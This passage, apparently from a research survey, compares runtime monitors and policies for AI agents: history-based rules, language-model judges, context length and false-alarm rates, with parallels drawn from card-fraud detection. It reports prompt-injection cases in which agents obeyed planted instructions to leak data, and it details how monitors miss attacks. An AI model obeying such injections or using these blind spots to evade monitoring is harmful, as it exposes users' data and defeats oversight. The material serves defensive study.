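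Their smallest experiment comes close to comparing rules with and without memory. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document containing hidden instructions to send secret merger plans to an outsider. One policy compared fixed security clearances, so the agent could read only files at or below its own level and email only people at or above it. This policy needs no history. The other policy allowed every read but blocked email to outsiders once both untrusted text and sensitive data might have influenced it.

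The unguarded agent leaked the plans in all five runs. With either policy in place, it leaked them in none and still completed a harmless task in all five. Using history therefore made no difference to these results, but the harmless task was an email to a colleague with a high clearance, which both policies allowed. The clearance policy would also have blocked the agent from emailing a public price list to an outsider, while the history-dependent policy would have allowed it. The experiment included no such email, so it couldn't detect the most likely benefit of using history.

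A larger test used AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a standard set of planted attacks. Every agent in the table below also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Allowlist of tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE with a rule on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with a rule on each argument's source | 0.9% | 62.5% |

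These success rates aren't comparable with Sapien's because they measure how often GPT-4o carried out one kind of attack, not what a fully hijacked agent could do.

The whole-context rule comes from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* and forbids any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted content. The argument-source rule checks where a call's destination came from, so it can allow a payment if the user or the operator's own records supplied the account. Both rules use the same graph, but the argument-source rule let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks at a similar level of security. The way a rule used the history therefore mattered far more here than the amount available.

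The allowlist comparison has the same confound as Sapien's test, because the argument-source rule adds both memory and limits on arguments. Moving from the allowlist to that rule stopped a further 2.2% of attacks but lowered task completion by 10.9 percentage points. Whether that is worth it depends on how common and harmful the attacks are.

### The share of violations that only memory catches

*LEANGUARD* comes closest to isolating the effect of history, because it sorts violations by the kind of rule they broke. Its policies combine checks on current facts, such as whether a flight has already departed, with checks on earlier events. They are written in Lean, and a proof guarantees that the checker's verdict matches the policy's logical definition for every possible history, though not that the policy itself is right.

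The researchers recorded 1,390 customer-service runs by five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with no monitor running. They then replayed the runs through LEANGUARD's rules and counted the forbidden calls that had changed something.

| Kind of rule broken | Calls |
|---|---|
| Earlier events only | 16 |
| Current facts only | 13 |
| Both | 1 |
| Outright prohibition | 3 |

Without its rules about earlier events, the policy would have stopped 17 of these 33 calls. Adding those rules would have stopped the other 16. This comparison changes only the history rules and keeps the agents, tasks and other rules the same. However, it was calculated from old recordings, and agents might have behaved differently after a refusal.

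The count is also small and covers only 28 runs by fairly small models. It probably leaves out some history-dependent violations, because the replay couldn't check whether a customer had agreed to a change. With the monitor on, LEANGUARD stopped 338 calls to change something without the customer's confirmation.

However, breaking a rule about order doesn't always cause harm, so half of the violations don't necessarily cause half of the harm. An agent that changes a phone contract before identifying the customer may still be dealing with the right person. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 unguarded retail runs in which the agent looked up general product information before authenticating the customer. This broke the shop's policy but doesn't seem to have harmed anyone, and the benchmark gave 13 of the runs full marks.

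### What the rules cost in completed tasks

Sapien's effect on ordinary work was small. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did without a policy. With the allowlist, they completed up to two fewer. On the Toolathlon subset, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs under Sapien and 45 without a policy.

Some of the lost tasks came from plainly wrong refusals. In one, the user asked about the "London Luxury Hotel", which didn't match the database's name for it, "London Luxury". In another, the user asked the agent to update a standing order for rent, and a language-model check rejected the change because the system had stored it as a one-time payment. A stateless rule with the same fixed name would also have made the hotel error, so memory didn't cause it. A rule that accepted whatever name the agent's hotel search had returned might even have avoided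 it.

On Toolathlon's full set of tasks, Sapien blocked about two actions per task, and the agent got past 84% of these blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked actions in only 20 of 388 runs, but 11 of those 20 runs failed, mostly because the task could not be completed without the blocked call.

Sapien can also permit work that a simpler rule forbids. In one case, a user asked an agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. One item required a reply, but the allowlist had excluded the email tool as too risky, so the task failed. Sapien waited until the agent had read the list, then allowed it to email only the list's sender. On Toolathlon, three of the four models completed more tasks under Sapien than under the allowlist, and Claude Opus 5 completed the same number.

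LEANGUARD's effect on task completion depended on the kind of work. Overall, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without it and 70.9% with it when refusals came with an explanation, a difference that could be chance. But the completion rate for retail tasks fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while the rates for airline and telecom tasks rose slightly. One possible reason for the retail drop is a rule that lets an agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the shop's own policy. That rule and a similar one in telecom were the sole reason for 164 of the 411 refusals based on earlier events. Those 164 refusals were false alarms by the benchmark's standard, although the monitor had applied its rules correctly.

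A second test of LEANGUARD produced a much larger effect but provides little evidence about the value of using history. On DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, the system cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut the completion rate of harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers had let the agents read data but not change it. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

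Enforcement sometimes helped agents complete their tasks. With FORGE, three leading models together completed 81.5% of τ²-bench's airline tasks, up from 74.7%, and 87.4% of its retail tasks, up from 86.3%. Most runs with a refusal still succeeded, including 52 of 68 in the airline tests. A refusal can send an agent back to a step it skipped, such as looking up a reservation before cancelling it.

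Kamath and colleagues report a similar gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on retail tasks, from 76.5% to 80.5%. But they count a task as completed only if the agent broke no rule, so tasks that the unguarded agent finished while breaking a rule don't count. With Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, Agent-C did slightly worse than AgentSpec even on this measure, at 35.8% against 38.7%.

The monitors also differ in how much they slow the agent down. FORGE typically reached a verdict in less than a millisecond and lengthened the customer-service runs by less than 7%. Agent-C took 44% longer than an unguarded agent on ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B. With Sapien, the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds, compared with 548 without a policy. Sapien's fixed checks took under a millisecond each, but writing the policy took about 148 seconds per task.

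Writing a new policy for each task also makes Sapien's verdicts harder to predict. A language model writes the rules only after the user makes a request, so the user can't learn them in advance, as they could with a published spending cap. Once the policy exists, anyone who has it and the record of earlier calls can work out what the fixed checks will allow.

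## Does a model-based monitor judge better when it reads more of the session?

Many monitors use a language model or a classifier trained on examples, rather than coded rules, to read text from the session and judge whether an action looks harmful. Unless someone adds a running total or a stored bit, such a monitor's only memory is the text the operator gives it. In tests, reading more of the session often helped these monitors catch harm spread over several steps. But some did worse as the text got longer, and the question the operator asked the model sometimes mattered more than the amount it read.

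### What the monitor can read

Suppose an agent opens a confidential customer list at step 3 and emails a spreadsheet to a contractor at step 40. Before the email goes out, the operator could give the monitor any of these inputs:

| Input | What the monitor has to go on |
|---|---|
| Latest action only | an email with an attachment |
| Last five steps | some formatting work, then the email |
| Written summary | "prepared a report for a contractor", if the summary leaves out the list |
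| Selected passages | the user's request, the opening of the list and the email, if the selection works |
| Whole transcript | all 40 steps, most of them irrelevant |

A summary can also be a running record of safety-relevant events, separate from the agent's own notes. *TRACE* (2026) describes MAGE, a system that keeps such a record in a "shadow memory" to detect threats that develop over long sessions.

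The monitor's job also depends on when it runs. *StepGuard* (2026) distinguishes between judging a proposed action from the steps so far and diagnosing a completed session. Good results on completed transcripts therefore don't show that a monitor will work during a session.

### The same model with different inputs

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) gave one language model, Gemma 4 26B, different views of the same sessions. In some sessions, a user split a harmful task into three to thirteen requests that each looked innocent. In others, a tool result contained a prompt injection. The harmless injection sessions also contained the malicious instruction, but the agent ignored it and finished the user's task.

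The monitor scored messages for suspicion from 1 to 10. Pramod and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 10% of harmless sessions, then counted the harmful sessions it flagged.

| What the monitor read | What it judged | Split-up tasks caught | Injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | the agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| Whole session so far | the intent of the tasks together | 95.6% | no usable threshold |
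| Whole session so far | the agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% |
| Quotes from the session | the quotes | 93.2% | 99.5% |

The first and third rows best isolate the effect of history, because the monitor judged the agent's action in both. Reading the whole session cut the share of missed attacks from 21.6% to 5.7% on split-up tasks and from 18.5% to 0.3% on injections.

The monitors in the second and third rows read the same transcript but were given different questions. The monitor that judged overall intent couldn't separate harmful injection sessions from harmless ones. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful session above a random harmless one, was 0.521, where guessing gives 0.5. Even at its best threshold, it flagged 63% of the harmless sessions. The malicious text was in the transcript whether or not the agent obeyed it, so a monitor that reacted to the text flagged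 both kinds of session.

The monitor judged about as well from selected quotes as from the full transcript. Using quotes didn't save any reading, though, because one model call had to read through the session to pick them and another had to score them.

All of these monitors often raised the alarm too early on split-up tasks. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the call that completed the harm. When the monitor read only the current message, its first flag fell inside this stretch in 33.4% of harmful sessions. Reading the whole session raised this to 43.3% when the monitor still judged the agent's action. When the monitor judged overall intent instead, the figure was only 16.6%, mostly because it flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step.

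An early flag still prevents the harm, so it counts towards coverage, but the agent might have refused the request anyway. Pramod and colleagues tested this by making versions of the sessions in which the agent refused at the point where it had originally started to do harm. Monitors that judged the agent's action still flagged 28 to 48% of these on most of the models tested. The monitor that judged overall intent typically gave the refusal message itself a score of 8 or 9 out of 10.

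These sessions were synthetic, and real ones are likely to be messier. The main monitor, a Gemma model, had also written the agent's messages and the tool results, though the researchers repeated the main comparisons with other models.

### A few recent steps

An operator can limit the monitor to the last few steps, which costs less than sending the whole transcript. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) compared a Claude Haiku judge that saw only the current action with one that also saw the three most recent actions. On 72 recorded sessions, the extra actions raised detection from 20 to 22 of the 38 violations, false alarms from 13 to 16 of the 34 safe sessions, and the time per check from 588 to 646 milliseconds. The differences in detection and false alarms are too small to show whether the extra actions helped.

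Dhodapkar and Pishori's own monitor replaces the text with a small record of the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It then looks up how often earlier sessions of the same type had a violation after reaching a similar state. It caught 36 of the 38 violations with 4 false alarms, and took less than a hundredth of a millisecond per check.

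The test favoured the structured summary, so this result is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The researchers labelled violations with largely the same rules that the monitor uses to update its record. The type of task also largely predicted whether there would be a violation. Every communication task ended in one, as did 80% of data-handling tasks, but only 3 to 4% of the others did. A monitor could therefore match the reported result without reading any history, by flagging every communication and data-handling task at the start. Across all 357 sessions in the study, this would have caught 97% of violations, with false alarms in 12% of safe sessions.

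*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested more window lengths, with GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor throughout. It used 639 sessions in which a coding agent starts doing something harmful at a known step, and 639 matched clean ones.

| Earlier steps included | Harmful sessions flagged | Share of those flagged in time | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 52% | 510 ms |
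| 3 | 60% | 56% | 620 ms |
| 5 | 62% | 59% | 710 ms |
| All | 60% | 55% | 850 ms |

"In time" means at the first harmful step or within the next three. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all harmful sessions caught in time, which is about 30% with no earlier steps, 37% with five, and 33% with all of them. Felicia and colleagues conclude that irrelevant early steps dilute the evidence.

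That explanation is plausible, but the drop from reading five steps to reading all of them is only a few points. The sessions were short, at 3 to 20 steps, so the result is weak evidence about sessions with hundreds. Felicia and colleagues also don't report false alarms for each window, so the five-step monitor may have flagged more sessions of every kind. With that window, it flagged 36.4% of the clean sessions in this collection but 5.6% in a separate test set, so an operator can't assume either rate will hold for their own agents.

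More history may not help if the harm comes from several agents working together. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor without memory and one that kept history both helped against a single compromised agent, but neither measurably protected against colluding agents.

### Reading an answer together with its question

Context can also matter within a single exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous scientific help. Anthropic's older system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the answer alone. An answer in coded language can look harmless without the prompt, so the new classifier reads the prompt along with the answer as the chatbot writes it.

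The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations and paid people to attack them. Attackers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The new system's failure rate was about half the old one's, but the old rate would have produced only about four failures in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could be chance. The new system also used a larger model to check answers, which increased the system's computation by about 50% and may account for some of the improvement.

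### When relevant evidence gets lost

Models differ greatly in how well they handle long texts. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested how well models pick the better of two responses to long inputs. A small decision model, Kev-4B, was right 78.0% of the time at about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Its accuracy was about 20 points lower at 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 it was 44.4%, no better than guessing, though that figure comes from only nine items. GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% at every length. An operator who chooses a small model to keep checks fast may therefore have to give it less to read.

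The position of the evidence can matter as much as the length of the text. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of reasoning tasks placed at the end of a 64,000-token text but only 8% of those placed in the middle. A monitor's input normally ends with the proposed action, but the event that makes the action dangerous could be anywhere, and in the customer list example it is near the beginning.

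A transcript can also be too short for a model to judge well. *ObjexMT* (2025) asked six models to infer a user's real goal from a series of manipulative messages, and all six did better on longer conversations. However, its "long" conversations began at 4,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 tokens, which is short for an agent session. The study also compared different conversations, not longer and shorter versions of the same ones, so the long ones may have been easier.

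A monitor can also detect a danger and then miss it later in the session. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a session in which a user asks for their latest note about a budget. The note contains an instruction to email a week of the user's search history to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The score from Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, crosses the alarm threshold while the agent is retrieving the search history, but falls to 0.15 when the agent sends it.

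If the operator acts only on the latest score, that monitor allows the harmful step. A stored bit such as "file read" would stay set even as the score fell. The operator could add such a bit by treating every alarm as permanent, but a single false alarm would then affect the rest of the session, much as a wrong label does in label creep.

Asking the model to spell out what the history means may not help much either. In *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether to use, ignore or update a stored fact about a user, or ask about it. When the models first had to state whether the fact was still current, accuracy rose by 0.6 points for one model and 3.3 for another, but neither gain was statistically significant.

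### Text written by other people

If the monitor reads web pages, files and emails from the session, an attacker's instructions in them can mislead it, just as they can mislead the agent.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor designed to reduce this risk. Claude Code is a coding agent, and auto mode uses a language model to approve or block its riskier actions. This monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results so that instructions hidden in them can't reach the monitor, and removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to approve an action.

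Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the monitor worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Given only the tool calls, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so the user's messages were useful history.

If tool results are removed, the monitor can't always tell where the agent got its information. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the monitor can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a search or made it up. The refund rule in Sapien also needs tool results, because it compares the payment with a list of transactions that the agent looked up. Code can make that comparison without following instructions hidden in the list, so an operator could give the tool results to a coded check and withhold them from the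 language model.

The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. A longer history contains more approvals that could be misread this way, so it can cause misses as well as prevent them.

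Dividing work among agents can also make it look as if the user approved something they didn't. When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction appears in the second agent's session where the user's message would normally be, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. Anthropic's monitor therefore checks the delegation itself, while the user's original request is still available.

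Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the monitor improved when it received selected facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Most of the added information described the current state of the system, not earlier steps in the session.

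The same article describes a coding study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the monitor's steady rate suggests that a capable model reading a trimmed transcript need not get worse as a session goes on.

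### When the rule itself disappears

A model can read only so much text at once, so agent software often cuts or summarises old parts of a session. A rule stated early in the session may then disappear. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, gives the example of an agent that must not delete release files unless a particular check succeeds. Comments, logs and tool results pile up until the software shortens the history, and the rule can go wrong in three ways:

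| Failure | What the model then reads |
|---|---|
| The rule drops out | "Finish the cleanup", with no mention of the check |
| The rule gets weaker | "Be careful when deleting release files" |
| The rule attaches to the wrong thing | the full rule, but about a different set of files |

Santos-Grueiro simulated sessions that exceeded the space available. Cutting off old text and keeping a rolling summary each failed to preserve the rules in 7 of 10 moderate cases and all 10 severe ones. Methods that reserved space for the rules, or copied them back in word for word, preserved them every time.

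The simulations forced these overflows, and none of the recorded sessions Santos-Grueiro examined had run out of space on its own. In a separate test of behaviour, the agents proposed no unsafe actions in 90 trials. A missing rule removes a safeguard, but the agent may still act safely without it.

The study is about agents, but a monitor that reads a shortened transcript faces the same problem. The operator can resend fixed rules with every check. A user's restrictions are harder to preserve because they are part of the history. If the user writes "don't email anyone outside the company" at step 2, a monitor that reads only the last five steps won't receive that instruction at step 40. Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to copy every active rule in full, check that they all fit before the model runs, and stop if they don't. For a monitor, that means storing user restrictions separately from the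 rest of the transcript.

### Rules in a different order

The verdict can depend on the order of the rules, even when every rule is present. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) reordered the rules given to four existing models without changing the wording.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% |
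| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% |

The largest drop, 7.4 points, came from DynaGuard, which its developers had trained specifically to apply an operator's rules. GuardReasoner improved by a similar amount, so the original order wasn't always better. Individual verdicts can also change when average accuracy barely does. The reasoning version of Qwen had almost the same accuracy in both tests, but its verdicts were only 89% consistent across orderings.

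Li and colleagues also took unsafe examples and removed only the rule that each had broken, which should have changed the verdict to "safe". DynaGuard's verdict changed in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen and 82% for Qwen with reasoning. *Verdict Without the Rule* found the same kind of insensitivity to rules in compliance judgements. When a user is blocked, the rule cited in the refusal may therefore not have caused it.

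Models apply rules less accurately when one rule modifies another. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models conversations and policies of about 20 rules each. The best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases. This fell to 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or extra conditions, and to 12.9% when the policies also used invented concepts. An exact match is a strict standard, since a monitor can rightly block an action after finding just one broken rule. But many rules about session history have exceptions or conditions, such as a ban on publishing unless a manager has approved the final text.

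Judges may also ignore a relevant earlier event that they have read. *CompliBench* (2026) tested models as judges of long customer-service conversations. The judges sometimes penalised the agent for not meeting a requirement that an earlier step had removed. The most common error was applying a rule from the wrong stage of the conversation, which accounted for 57.2% of errors on compliant turns and 70.3% of errors on turns that broke a rule.

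One response is to give the monitor fewer rules. In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that finds the relevant policy in a tree of 73 and then reviews the action under that policy. The classification takes about 58 milliseconds, and a full review, including the search and a separate permission check, takes about 240 milliseconds. But the search found the right policy only 93.1% of the time. When it fails, the monitor applies the wrong policy and so still misses the right rule.

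### A hundred checks in one session

Even a very low false-alarm rate adds up when the monitor checks every action. Suppose it wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless actions, and each error is independent of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a rate of 0.1% and 100 actions, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

| False alarms per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
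|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 33.0% | 98.2% |

The last row uses the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode. The same formula helps explain why Dhodapkar and Pishori's language-model judge did poorly. Their sessions averaged about eight steps, so a judge that wrongly flagged only 6% of actions would raise a false alarm in about 38% of safe sessions, the rate they found for the judge without memory.

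In practice, errors are not independent, especially when the monitor reads history. Suppose that at action 20 an agent opens a harmless security report that quotes an attack. If the monitor reads the full transcript, the quotation is part of its input for each of the next 80 checks. If the quotation pushes the score over the threshold once, it will probably do so again. A monitor without memory can also repeat errors, for example when an agent keeps running the same unusual command, but it doesn't carry a suspicious passage over to unrelated actions.

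This changes who is affected by false alarms. At a rate of 0.1% per action, sessions of 100 actions average one false alarm per ten sessions. If the errors are independent, about 9.5% of sessions have at least one false alarm, and nearly all of those have only one. If each error instead leads to 80 false alarms in the same session, the same per-action rate affects only one session in 800, but the user in that session can hardly get anything done.

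Retrying may fix an error caused by random variation in the model's output. It won't help if the cause is still in the transcript, and it may make things worse because the history now also contains a refusal and a second attempt. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance that any three given harmless actions would all be blocked would be about one in 16 million. So when a harmless session reaches the three-block limit, the blocks almost certainly share a cause.

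Missed harmful actions can be linked in the same way. If a monitor misses 17% of harmful actions independently, an attack that needs five such actions will almost never get through. But if the monitor has treated an earlier message as permission for the whole attack, it may allow all five.

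## How far back do fraud systems look, and what do the false alarms cost?

Banks and payment companies have judged payments by an account's history for decades, with far more data than anyone has on AI agents. In their experiments, adding some recent history usually improved fraud detection a great deal. There is much less evidence that a long history beats a short one, partly because few studies vary only the length. Because fraud is so rare, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts.

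### Scoring a card payment

Thieves often test stolen card details with small online purchases before using or selling them. Each purchase looks ordinary on its own, but a dozen in ten minutes is suspicious. To catch this pattern, a fraud system combines facts about the current payment, such as its amount, time and country, with counts and sums of recent payments on the same card.

*Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues, 2016) gives a worked example with a 24-hour window. The example's counts and sums cover only earlier payments.

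| Payment | Amount | Count, last 24 hours | Sum, last 24 hours | Count, same type and country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Jan, 18:20, shop, Luxembourg | €250 | 0 | €0 | 0 |
| 1 Jan, 20:35, shop, Luxembourg | €400 | 1 | €250 | 1 |
| 1 Jan, 22:30, cash machine, Luxembourg | €250 | 2 | €650 | 0 |
| 2 Jan, 00:50, shop, Germany | €50 | 3 | €900 | 0 |
| 2 Jan, 19:18, shop, Germany | €100 | 3 | €700 | 1 |

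By the last row, the first payment is more than 24 hours old and no longer counts. The zero in the fourth row shows that the card has just moved to a new country.

A velocity rule sets a limit on one of these numbers, such as five payments an hour. The `count` and `sum` conditions in AWS's AgentCore work the same way. A statistical model can weigh hundreds of counts and sums together. According to *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020), modern systems combine rules with decision-tree models that rely heavily on counts and sums kept for each cardholder. These don't record the order of payments, so some newer models process the payments in sequence instead.

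How much history a system uses can also depend on what it does with the result. Jurgovsky's doctoral thesis, *Context-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2019), describes the two-stage process at Worldline, a large European payment processor, based on an interview with one of its fraud experts. The first stage has about 100 milliseconds to approve or refuse a payment. It mostly applies hand-written rules to a shortened history and refuses only obvious fraud, because a mistaken refusal is so inconvenient for the customer. The second stage checks approved payments against the full history and alerts investigators, who can call the customer or block the card.

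Worldline therefore uses its shortest history for automatic refusals and its longest for cases that a person will review. Customers would have had trouble predicting the outcome of either stage, because the first had several hundred rules, the second had several thousand, and the active set changed drastically from month to month.

### Windows from an hour to a week

Whitrow and colleagues (2009) proposed the method of counts and sums that many later studies adopted, with windows of 24, 60 or 168 hours. According to Correa Bahnsen and colleagues, Whitrow's team argued that a total over 101 payments is unlikely to be more informative than one over 100. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues add that old payments become less useful because people's spending changes over the years.

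Their own experiment used eight windows, from one hour to a week. The data came from a European card processor and covered 236,735 payments from 2012 and 2013, of which 1.5% were fraudulent. They had picked a group of payments with an unusually high fraud rate. They measured results in money:

savings = (value of fraud caught − cost of handling alerts) ÷ total value of fraud

Adding counts and sums to the facts about each payment at least doubled the average savings. Narrower counts, such as payments of the same type in the same country, raised savings by another 16%.

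A further 13% came from checking whether the customer was paying at an unusual time of day. The ordinary average of 2:00, 3:00, 22:00 and 23:00 is 12:30, when the customer never shops. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues therefore treat the times as points on a 24-hour clock face, which puts the average at 0:30. They recommend using at least a week of payments for this check, since a few purchases are not enough to establish a habit.

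The best window therefore depends on what the system is trying to detect. Jurgovsky notes that fraud tends to come in bursts of up to 24 hours, so designers often set windows for counts and sums between a day and a few days. Habits take longer to measure, but the results from Correa Bahnsen and colleagues can't show where a longer window stops helping, because the researchers gave their models all eight windows together and didn't report what each contributed.

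### Five payments or ten?

Jurgovsky tested history length more directly in a study first published in 2018. It compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with an LSTM, a neural network that reads events in order and keeps a running memory. The LSTM read either five or ten payments, ending with the one it had to judge. The random forest received that last payment either alone or with counts and sums summarising the earlier ones.

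Both models were trained on payments from March and April and tested on payments from May. The test covered 4.7 million payments in shops, of which 0.05% were fraudulent, and 3.3 million online, of which 0.42% were fraudulent. The scores below summarise how well each model kept false alarms down as it caught more fraud. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the fraud rate.

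| Payments | Information about each payment | Random forest, two runs | LSTM, 5 payments | LSTM, 10 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In shops | basic facts | 0.138, 0.135 | 0.200 | 0.229 |
| In shops | basic facts, timing, counts and sums | 0.241, 0.242 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| Online | basic facts | 0.179, 0.179 | 0.180 | 0.178 |
| Online | basic facts, timing, counts and sums | 0.394, 0.404 | 0.380 | 0.402 |

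For in-store payments, using the sequence of past payments helped when the models had only basic facts. Once they also had timing, counts and sums, the simpler random forest did about as well as the sequence model. For online payments, the extra features more than doubled both models' scores, and using the sequence made no clear difference. Lengthening the sequence from five payments to ten had no consistent effect in either setting.

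Models with similar scores can catch different frauds. When Jurgovsky set each model to catch 20% of the fraud, the random forests and LSTMs agreed on only about 25% of the shop frauds that either caught, and 35% of the online ones. Some of this disagreement was chance, since different versions of the LSTM agreed with each other on only 38% of shop frauds. But the order of transactions may still help with particular cases even when it doesn't raise the overall score.

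### Hundreds of payments

Newer systems read much more. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa model that reads up to 512 payments per card, more than two years' worth for most cardholders. The researchers trained it on data from 30 million cardholders, and it beat Visa's existing system by 111% on an internal measure of abnormal-behaviour detection. The model uses a transformer, the design behind most language models. When the researchers replaced the transformer with an LSTM or a similar older network, the improvement fell to 44% or 40%.

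The model's design therefore made a large difference with the same data available. The researchers capped the history at 512 payments to keep computing requirements predictable and don't report testing a shorter cap, so these results don't show whether the second year of payments helps.

*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a live trial at the payment company Ant International of a model that reads up to 300 past payments. From June to October 2026, Ant randomly divided about 28 million payments among this model and two others, with the same limit on how often each could intervene. Chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a dispute, made up a 37.7% smaller share of payment value under the new model than under Ant's previous system. This is strong evidence for the new model as a whole, but the new model also differed from the old one in design and training, so the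 trial doesn't isolate the effect of a longer history.

Many payments have no history to read, including 77% of test payments among Ant's small-business merchants. The other 23% carried about 86% of the risk, so a model based on history could still be useful there. An operator of AI agents can't assume that most of the risk falls where there is history, because an attack can come in the first few actions of a new session.

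*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a study at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is the clearest test of whether a model uses what is in the history. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 5,650 payments by customers who had each made at least three earlier ones. It judged each payment three times, and only the history, which held at most 15 payments, differed between runs. The last two columns compare the results with those of a regularly retrained decision-tree model.

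| History supplied | Payments blocked | Share of fraud caught | Share of blocks that were fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own | 4.5% | 24.7 points higher | 9.3 points higher |
| Another customer's | 60.6% | 53.8 points higher | 24.9 points lower |
| None | 1.9% | 9.8 points lower | 9.1 points lower |

Only 223 of the payments were fraudulent, so with the wrong history the model must have blocked at least 59% of the genuine ones. In this test, no history was much safer for genuine customers than someone else's history. An agent monitor that attaches events to the wrong session could do similar damage.

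A fraud system may not need a language model to benefit from payment history. On the full set of 16,140 payments, Tan and colleagues also tested a small recurrent network that read up to ten earlier payments. It did about as well overall as Sonnet with the customer's history, catching slightly more fraud but raising more false alarms.

How well a model detects fraud also depends on the kinds of events it uses. *Multi-Stream Temporal Fusion for Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) measured how well a model ranked fraudulent users above genuine ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.857 using payments and logins, and 0.998 using payments and the platform's own past decisions to allow or deny. The second score may be so high partly because those past decisions and the fraud labels are closely related.

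If a system uses its past decisions, one wrongful refusal can also lead to others, as with AWS's example rule about refused balance lookups. To correct the first refusal, the company would have to remove it from the history and review any later refusals that relied on it.

### Changing behaviour and late labels

A fraud system uses both the account's recent payment history and the older, labelled payments that trained the model. Both can go out of date as customers move house or start new hobbies and thieves change tactics. Lucas, in another doctoral thesis on card fraud, measured how card data shifted from day to day and found distinct patterns in different parts of the calendar.

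In Tan and colleagues' data, the number of frauds ranged from 38 to 90 a week for seven weeks, then reached 235 and 103 in the last two. A single coordinated attack accounted for 206 of the 235. A decision-tree model retrained each month caught 9 percentage points more of that attack than one that was never retrained. Sonnet caught 38 points more than the model without retraining. It had seen no labelled examples of the attack, but it could compare each payment with the same customer's recent ones. Recent account history can therefore make up for some of what old training data lacks.

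Retraining can't help until the company learns which payments were fraudulent. Customers may not dispute a payment for weeks, and Han and colleagues note that chargebacks can arrive months later. Some payments in their live trial had only 11 days of follow-up, so the final losses will probably be higher. The fraud labels can also be wrong, because some customers falsely dispute purchases they made. According to Jurgovsky, Worldline's investigators believe the customer unless there is clear evidence otherwise.

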